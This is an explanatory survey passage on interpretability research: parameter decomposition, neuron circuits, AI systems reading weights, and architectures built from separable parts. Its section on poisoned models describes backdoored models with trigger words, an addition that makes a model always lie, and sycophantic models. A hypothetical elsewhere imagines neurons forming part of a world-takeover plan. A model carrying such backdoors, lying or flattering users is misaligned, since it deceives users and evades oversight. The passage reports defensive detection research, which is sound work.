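Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, and decomposed the remaining 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000 of them.

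On average, 205 subcomponents are active at each token position, or 2.1 per cent of those in use. Each consists of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so the active subcomponents at one position contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers on average. The reduction is largest in some of the attention matrices. For example, the second layer's query matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, but only 15 of its subcomponents are in use.

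Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to newlines. The subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents in an automated test of coherence, after the researchers filtered out very low importances. The decomposed model predicts text somewhat less well than the original, and a long enough search can still find masks that break it.

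A subcomponent can be active without being important, because later layers may cancel its output or make no use of it. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is a problem", and not after "she" or "they". It can affect the model only by directing attention to an earlier token, and the key subcomponents it matches respond to "it", "there" and "here". The matching is rather crude, so a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

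### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a "previous-token head", an attention head that attends mostly to the token just before the current one. In this model, a head in the second layer places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly. The heads could have separate mechanisms for doing this or share one.

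VPD can answer this because a subcomponent of a query or key matrix can extend over all the heads in a layer. If x_q is the current token's vector and x_k an earlier token's, a head's score for that earlier token becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (x_q · V_c) (U_cᵀ R U_c′) (V_c′ · x_k)

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents, while R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and this distance, so researchers can compute it before running the model on any text. Kamath and colleagues split scores in a similar way, but between SAE latents.

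One pair stood out, with a query subcomponent that is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key subcomponent that is important on 99.8 per cent. In several heads, their connection is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had almost no effect. This is good evidence for a single mechanism that spans several heads, and a study that used heads as its units would have divided it.

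The heads seem to use this shared mechanism to carry different information. The researchers compared the parts of the residual stream that each head reads from and found about as little overlap as between random matrices. They describe this evidence as weak.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines and is important on about 16 per cent of tokens. Together they direct attention to boundaries in the text that are further back than the previous token. How far back varies from head to head.

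Subcomponents that matter on nearly every token also point to a weakness in VPD, which separates mechanisms by finding tokens where one matters and the other doesn't. If two mechanisms in a layer both mattered on every token, the importance values would give no basis for separating them.

### Why the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues built an attribution graph with subcomponents as its nodes. The strength of an edge is

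attr(s → t) = (∂a_t / ∂a_s) · a_s · g_s

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target subcomponents, and g_s is the source's importance. They block the gradient from passing through any other subcomponent, so the edge measures only direct effects. They also retrain the importance values for this one prediction, to leave out subcomponents that matter only for predicting other tokens.

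The resulting graph has 150 subcomponents, with two main pathways to the prediction "her". One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to words for women, among other things. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", using query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token. Attention therefore seems to pick up the gender information because "princess" is the previous token, not because it refers to a person. Ablating the last subcomponent on this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost", passes through the third layer's MLP and makes pronouns more likely after a verb.

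The researchers then built a second graph without random or adversarial masks, keeping subcomponents that were enough to produce "her" with all the others removed. It has only six subcomponents, which almost exactly match the strongest ones in the two pathways. The table gives the probability of "her" when they ran the model with each graph.

| Graph | Subcomponents | All others removed as far as their importance allows | Others masked at random | Others masked adversarially |
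|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built with adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Built without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The graph of six leaves out subcomponents that suppress other predictions, so certain mixtures of the supposedly irrelevant parts can overwhelm it. It still looks excellent by the usual standard, because it is short and readable, gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and also works on "The lady lost". Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much existing research on circuits has the same problem, because other methods rarely test their circuits against adversarial masks.

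The problem with the larger graph is that most of it is unexplained. The two pathways explain only a few of its 150 subcomponents, and the researchers say they did not try to understand the rest. Even this graph loses some of the probability under adversarial masks, so it is still incomplete.

The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the "princess" graph. Its small version also has six. When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with only the six from the "prince" graph, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

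### Changing the emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o", without changing how it uses colons and semicolons elsewhere.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and left its reading direction V alone, so that it would still respond to the same things. They replaced its writing direction U with the direction that makes the model predict "o":

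W′ = W − (U + α u_o / ‖u_o‖) Vᵀ

Here u_o is the direction for "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the subcomponent's negative reading on emoticons. After the edit, the model began to predict "o" after the eyes of an emoticon, without further training.

For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix, to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The hand edit is therefore most attractive when labelled examples are scarce, or when someone needs to know exactly what has changed. The comparison doesn't count the 400,000 training steps used for the decomposition.

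Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked emoticons as the example because the model had subcomponents devoted to them. A fact or habit spread over dozens of subcomponents would be harder to edit. The result shows that at least one subcomponent does what its activating examples suggest.

### Grouping and size

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may need several matrices. VPD's final step therefore groups subcomponents into components. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups when this shortens the description of what the model uses. The length of the description is

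Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it, and α sets the cost of large groups.

Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so log₂ k is about 10, and α is 1. Two subcomponents that are each important on 100 tokens cost 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200 if they stay separate. If they are important on the same 100 tokens, merging them lowers the cost to 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200. If their tokens never overlap, merging them raises the cost to 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400, so they stay separate.

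Bushnaq and colleagues regard this grouping step as unfinished. It groups subcomponents only when they are important at the same token, so it would miss a mechanism whose query acts at one position and whose key acts at another. They did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. Grouping after training also makes the masks stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one component, only their joint removal should matter, but VPD has already trained them to be removable separately.

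The attribution graphs are incomplete explanations too. They estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't contain the rule that turns the inputs into the output, so nobody could run a graph in place of the model. There is also no general measure of how simple a mechanism is. Low rank and infrequent use are stand-ins, and Bushnaq and colleagues see no reason to think they are the best ones.

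The most obvious limit is the size of the decomposed model, which is about 6,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The computation required could be a serious obstacle to decomposing models that large. Training the importance network took about twice as much computation as training the language model itself, by a rough estimate that multiplies parameters by training tokens. The researchers expect larger models to need larger importance networks, and deeper models may also need more steps in each adversarial search.

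Other researchers had already applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, but only to a single layer. Goodfire said in May 2026 that it wanted to move to larger models, but that the technique would probably need more work first. No full decomposition of a larger language model appears to have followed by early October 2026. A later Goodfire experiment, which suppressed the model's German by rescaling one subcomponent, used the same 67-million-parameter model.

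## Reading the network's own neurons and weights

Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and parameter decomposition all require researchers to train something new, which can be larger than the model they want to explain. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are already part of the model, so using them as components requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Many researchers gave up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic, but work from 2026 suggests they may have given up too early.

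### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many neurons and how many SAE latents are needed to account for a behaviour. Earlier comparisons represented an MLP layer by its output vector, whose coordinates mix the contributions of all its neurons. If the only active neuron has an activation of 3 and output weights (1, 1), the output is (3, 3), which has two active coordinates. The paper uses the neurons' activations instead.

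Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. The researchers paired each sentence with one that needs the other verb form, such as "The athletes that the managers like". They took the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities, and measured m, the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find the important neurons and another 40 to test them.

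Their attribution method, RelP, gives each neuron v a score, averaged over the pairs:

Attr(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the sentence and v(x′) is its activation on the paired one. A neuron that responds to sport would be equally active on both, so it would score zero. The last factor is a slope, the change in m per unit change in the neuron's activation.

An ordinary slope can be misleading when the model is nonlinear. A common remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points. RelP uses only one slope, taken from a simplified copy of the model. Llama's MLP layers use the function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP freezes σ(x) at its value for the current sentence.

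Suppose neurons A and B contribute 3 and −1 to x. Then x is 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. With σ(x) frozen, A contributes 3 × 0.88 = 2.64 and B contributes −0.88, which add up to exactly 1.76. The ordinary slope at this point, 1.09, would give 3.27 and −1.09, a total of 2.18. RelP also freezes attention patterns and normalisation, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the slope for each, because otherwise it would count their product twice.

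The researchers then tested the highest-scoring neurons in the original model. They replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where "none" means that every neuron has its average value. If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with no neurons preserved and 4.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the score close to 0. Both scores concern only the model's output, so they are a weaker test of faithfulness than a comparison of the computations themselves.

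With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both scores. Neurons also did well when the researchers used single sentences instead of matched pairs, which is useful because most behaviours have no ready-made opposite to form a pair with.

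The comparison covers one grammatical skill in detail and uses one public collection of SAEs for Llama, although results from two Gemma models supported the same conclusions. The attention layers kept running, so a circuit of 200 neurons doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. A small circuit can also consist entirely of polysemantic neurons.

Arora and colleagues returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas to test whether neuron circuits are also readable. They traced 257 important neurons in the chat version of the same Llama model and selected 23 that had informative descriptions written by a language model. These neurons fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers already knew those groups when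 they selected the neurons, which makes the match less surprising.

The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model answered with the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. But more than 200 of the original 257 neurons do not appear in the simplified diagram, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

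### One neuron, one main job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued more broadly in his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a single main meaning, which researchers had missed because of poor tools and explanations. He had helped establish the opposite view in 2020 by co-writing a paper about a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model from Google, that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The paper, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, describes the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

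Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that foxes' faces activate it, but a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. These extra cases are the strongest part of the argument. It is easy to find something that two pictures have in common, but the V-shape theory also predicts which other pictures should activate the neuron. The cat legs in the original description fit the theory less obviously.

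Cammarata thinks neurons look mixed because of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from one pattern to related ones, and then to patterns related to those. His example is a language-model neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated. Under the superposition hypothesis, by contrast, the patterns that share a neuron need not be related.

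If Cammarata is right, a careful investigator should usually be able to find the links between the things a neuron responds to. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay, a neuron in a frontier language model that was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

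He supports the general claim with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open 32-billion-parameter model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, gave similar results. The technical companion paper meant to give the details had not yet been published when IBTimes UK covered the essay in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

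"Pole" appears to refer to the sign of a neuron's activation. In the gated MLP layers of Qwen and Llama models, each neuron multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If the first sum is 2, a second sum of 1.5 gives an activation of 2.64, while −1.5 gives −2.64 and pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. A neuron can therefore respond to different inputs, and have different effects, when its activation is positive than when it is negative. Arora and colleagues label the two signs separately, and the "say a capital" neuron that they changed has that function only when its activation is negative.

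On this reading, a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole would count as two successes in the audit. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and whether one pole of a neuron does is independent of whether the other does, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

### From 1.7 per cent to 70 per cent

The most quoted comparison concerns GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, but the two figures measure different things, which is a larger problem.

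The 2023 project tested how well a description predicts a neuron's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote a description from passages that strongly activated the neuron. A language model then used only that description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The 1.7 per cent are the neurons whose estimates scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.7 means the estimates explain roughly half the variation in the neuron's activation.

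A neuron can fail this test and still have one main meaning. Suppose a neuron responds only to words beginning with "pr", but far more strongly to some than to others. "Words beginning with 'pr'" would be a correct description, but it wouldn't predict the strengths well, so the neuron could score below 0.7. A neuron would also fail if it had a clear meaning that GPT-4 didn't recognise. The 2023 figure was therefore not an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning. The new figure also benefits from much better AI tools, and no one has published a comparison that separates their effect from that of the looser criterion. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen, since those figures come from different models as well as different tests.

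### How loose is "one meaning"?

Some OpenAI employees praised the essay as a historic result, while interpretability researchers were more restrained. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

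The audit's categories partly support this objection. The published summary has categories for neurons with one job, neurons with two related jobs and neurons "not yet understood", but none for neurons with two unrelated jobs. An arbitrary mixture would presumably be counted as "not yet understood". Cammarata defends this way of counting by saying that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't found a good explanation yet. The "pr" neuron shows that this is sometimes true, but if every failure to find a common theme means only that someone should look harder, no neuron could count as evidence against him. A fairer test would be to have people look for themes in artificial neurons made by mixing the activating texts of two real ones. If they also "explained" most of these mixtures, the 90 per cent figure would mean little.

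The essay also addresses neurons with several meanings. Cammarata would still count such a neuron as a single unit whose meanings belong together, because the network treats them as similar. In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the InceptionV1 neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, since both sides agree about which pictures activate the neuron. There is still a practical difference, because someone who wants to know whether the model has recognised a car has to look at other neurons as well as the one that detects V shapes.

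Nanda's other objection concerns such combinations. Even if people understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, as Hindustan Times describes it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. A list of correct labels for single neurons would not reveal this. Cammarata expects explanations to get easier as they accumulate, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception, though he calls the most optimistic version of this view highly speculative.

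Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers. The residual stream has no natural axes, and evidence from parameter decomposition suggests that some attention mechanisms span several heads. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use a set of tools rather than any single method. He considers MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable, and expects parameter decomposition to handle attention and another method to handle the residual stream.

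### AI systems that read raw weights

Cammarata's audit relied on AI tools to interpret neurons. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post suggesting that an AI system could sometimes interpret a network from its weights, without running it. They printed the weights of small networks as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, what the networks had learned to do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the results. Astra named the right game for each of four game-playing networks and the right shape for each of three networks that draw shapes. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two small language models was sycophantic (excessively agreeable). It succeeded with all three pairs of models once it could also look at their attention patterns.

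In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated some of the experiments in three days. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have used information in the weights.

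Most of that information was in the first layer. Each network's input was a 10 × 10 board with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so every first-layer weight corresponded to a known square and kind of object. During training, the weights for squares where an object never appeared received no updates and stayed small. The first layer was therefore close to a map of where things appear in the game, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap.

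Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. In two of them, Astra mostly recovered the layout but not the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but said the player catches moles by stepping on them. The player actually has to stand on a mole and choose the action that normally does nothing. In the other game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly said that the player dodges moving hazards to reach a target on the bottom row, but missed that the spaceship fires them and called the game Frogger each time.

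Kundu also trained networks without a board, using the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It did worse at identifying a network's training data, answering "English" in all 15 attempts with small language models, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters.

### What a successful edit proves

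Astra also edited weights. The MIT group gave it Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra could run the model a limited number of times on practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction that the MLPs of two layers write to the residual stream, and subtracted this direction from 131,072 of their weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. The model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

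Kundu's replication makes this less convincing as evidence that Astra had found the component responsible for the fault. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the same model's score from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 per cent without removing any internal direction. It changed only how the model chose its output tokens, by making the choice more random and adjusting the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21 per cent. Since different changes can make the same fault disappear, a higher score doesn't show that an edit removed its cause. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likewise warns that an AI system may find a successful edit by search, without understanding the network.

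Such repairs also don't yet work reliably. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several AI systems on 42 tasks that involve reading, fixing and writing weights. The best systems could read small networks and write working control programs as weights, but they could not repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### Networks that are easy to take apart

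Astra could also write a network from scratch, choosing every weight in a single reply. One of its networks, with 20,486 weights, scored 517 on the game Breakout. A network of the same design that the MIT group trained in the usual way scored 25, but it was probably a weak baseline, because better-tuned training reaches much higher scores. When the Turing Institute repeated the experiment three times, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

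Astra's network is unusually easy to decompose. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two of those six track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions and asked each to translate them into an ordinary computer program, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tested.

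These results don't carry over to ordinary networks, in which training sets nearly every weight and nobody has assigned jobs to the units. Astra's approach also depends on having a rule to write down. When the researchers asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, the results were about 50 per cent accurate, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network. Networks with a known design could still be useful for testing decomposition methods, because researchers would know the correct answer in advance.

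### Looking for a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also tried to find a hidden fault in a model before running it, which is the use that matters most for safety. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters, and one model in each pair produced gibberish whenever its input contained a secret trigger word. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training. When the researchers added them only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in six.

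In a harder test, Astra had to identify which of two small additions to a model was malicious. One malicious addition, for example, made the model always lie. Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. When the malicious behaviour appeared only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

Astra never identified a trigger or correctly described what a malicious model would do. In the easiest test, its evidence was that certain rare tokens had trained weights in one model and untouched weights in the other. It took these tokens to be the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to produce.

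## Models built from separable parts

Unlike Astra's Breakout network, ordinary models have no planned parts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues point out in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that developers train networks on inputs and outputs, with little regard for the mechanisms in between. A model with entangled mechanisms gets the same low loss as one with separable parts if it predicts the next token equally well. No decomposition method can find separable parts in a model that has none, so some researchers change the architecture or the training to build them in from the start.

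### A quarter of a million experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that runs only a few of them on each token. Developers mostly use this design to save computation. These models usually have too few experts for each to specialise, so one expert covers many unrelated subjects. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model, MONET, with 262,144 experts in every layer.

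Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory. By Park and colleagues' estimate, an earlier design with a million experts of one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. MONET builds its experts from interchangeable halves instead. In the simpler of its two versions, each layer has 512 bottom halves, which read the input, and 512 top halves, which write the output. Any bottom i can work with any top j:

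E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

Pairing each of 512 bottom halves with each of 512 top halves gives 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves. Four times as many experts would require twice as many halves, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. The router scores bottoms and tops separately, then multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. If bottoms 3 and 8 score 0.7 and 0.3, and tops 5 and 6 score 0.6 and 0.4, then expert (3, 5) gets a weight of 0.42, (3, 6) gets 0.28, (8, 5) gets 0.18 and (8, 6) gets 0.12.

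The second version splits each expert's neurons and output coordinates into a left and a right half, and it performed better than the first. With 4.1 billion parameters, it averaged 51.1 per cent on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 52.0 per cent for an ordinary model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text. In the same tests, replacing the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions made a much larger difference, lowering its average from 57.1 to 47.3 per cent. But Park and colleagues trained MONET on only 100 billion tokens. A conventional mixture-of-experts model in their comparison, OLMoE, gained about 7 points between 100 billion and 5 trillion tokens, and nobody knows whether MONET would improve as much with that much training.

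### Removing one subject at a time

Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other. On average, each of 14 subjects got 2.2 per cent of the experts, so roughly 70 per cent had no subject. They then removed each subject's experts in turn and tested the model on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

Across the 14 removals, scores fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on the removed subject and 0.2 on the others. Chemistry fell most, by 5.5 points, followed by biology, by 4.7, while law fell by only 0.8. Removing the chemistry experts also lowered the biology score by 2.4 points. All these drops are small partly because a MONET of this size scores about 35 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

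The same procedure was much less selective in other models. When the researchers suppressed SAE latents in Gemma 2, the biology score fell by 4 to 6 points whichever subject they targeted, which suggests that the SAE's reconstruction errors caused most of the damage. In an ordinary model, suppressing the biology neurons lowered the biology score by 5.1 points, but suppressing the history neurons lowered it by 8.0.

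The clearest results come from a version of MONET trained on computer code. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance of solving a programming problem at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
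| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Removing the Java experts had the largest side effect, a loss of 5.3 points in Python. This is good evidence that MONET's experts can separate closely related skills. However, the researchers supplied the list of subjects, as in the work on weights for mathematics in ordinary models.

The word "removed" can also mislead, because each half is shared by 512 experts and switching off one expert leaves its weights in place for the others. These tests measure what the model can do while the experts are off, not how quickly further training would restore the ability.

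### Rewriting a layer as many sublayers

MONET has to be trained from scratch. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained model and trains a replacement for one of its MLP layers, called a Mixture of Decoders (MxD). Each active latent in a transcoder can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the output. With 32 active latents, the output can vary in at most 32 directions, even if the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

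An MxD's parts are whole matrices. The layer first computes a dense vector z of neuron activations, much as the original MLP does. A gate then picks a few sublayers, each of which transforms z in its own way:

y = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z, where W_n = D diag(c_n)

Here a_n is the weight the gate gives to sublayer n. All the sublayers share one matrix D, and each has its own list of numbers, c_n, that rescales D's output coordinates. Suppose D turns z into (2, 3), and the gate selects two sublayers with a weight of 1 each. If their scaling lists are (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the lists add up to (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying (2, 3) by this sum, coordinate by coordinate, gives the output (1, 4.5).

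Sharing D makes it practical to use a very large number of sublayers. For GPT-2 Small, Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490. Storing a separate matrix for each would take about 51 billion numbers, while D and the scaling lists together take 19 million. Every sublayer also keeps the full rank of D as long as no scaling number is zero, so it isn't confined to a few directions.

Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with transcoders of the same size in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level they tried, the model's prediction loss was lower with the MxD in place than with the transcoder. The MxD's error in reconstructing the layer's output was up to ten times smaller. Individual MxD sublayers were about as good as transcoder latents at detecting topics, such as categories of news, and at steering the model's text.

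Comparisons at equal sparsity favor MxDs, however, because they match only the number of active parts. An active latent contributes one direction scaled by one number, whereas an active sublayer applies a matrix to thousands of neuron activations that are no easier to interpret than before. A researcher can learn from examples when a sublayer is active, but learning what it does is harder. The layers also tended to develop one shared sublayer that performs a common transformation, so some of the computation is never split by topic.

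### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI took the most drastic approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end. When each neuron has so few connections, a concept can't easily be spread across many parts of the model.

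To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks that required the model to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining parts. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar prediction loss.

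The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the token that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The components involved have 41 edges in all, including connections outside this circuit.

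A circuit for nested lists allowed a stronger test because it predicted a mistake. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far to determine whether to close one bracket or two. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The model should therefore close one bracket instead of two when a nested list is long, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

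The search used to find these circuits has a serious weakness, because by deleting the right parts it can build a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and again found smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. He then searched for a circuit that predicts "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The full model doesn't do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Drori set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and he attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. Still, the 16-fold figure comes from a search of this kind, so it is less secure than the bracket prediction.

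Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They deleted a weight and had a language model write a rule describing where the predictions changed. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage, on text not used to write the rule. In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero MLP weights had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, and a rule for when a weight matters is only part of an explanation.

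### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

Gradient routing lets the developer choose what each part of the model will contain, whereas the methods described so far leave this to training. During training, each text produces gradients, which indicate how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better. Cloud and colleagues multiply these gradients by masks that depend on the text, so that chosen material changes only a chosen region of the network. The model still uses all its weights when it makes a prediction.

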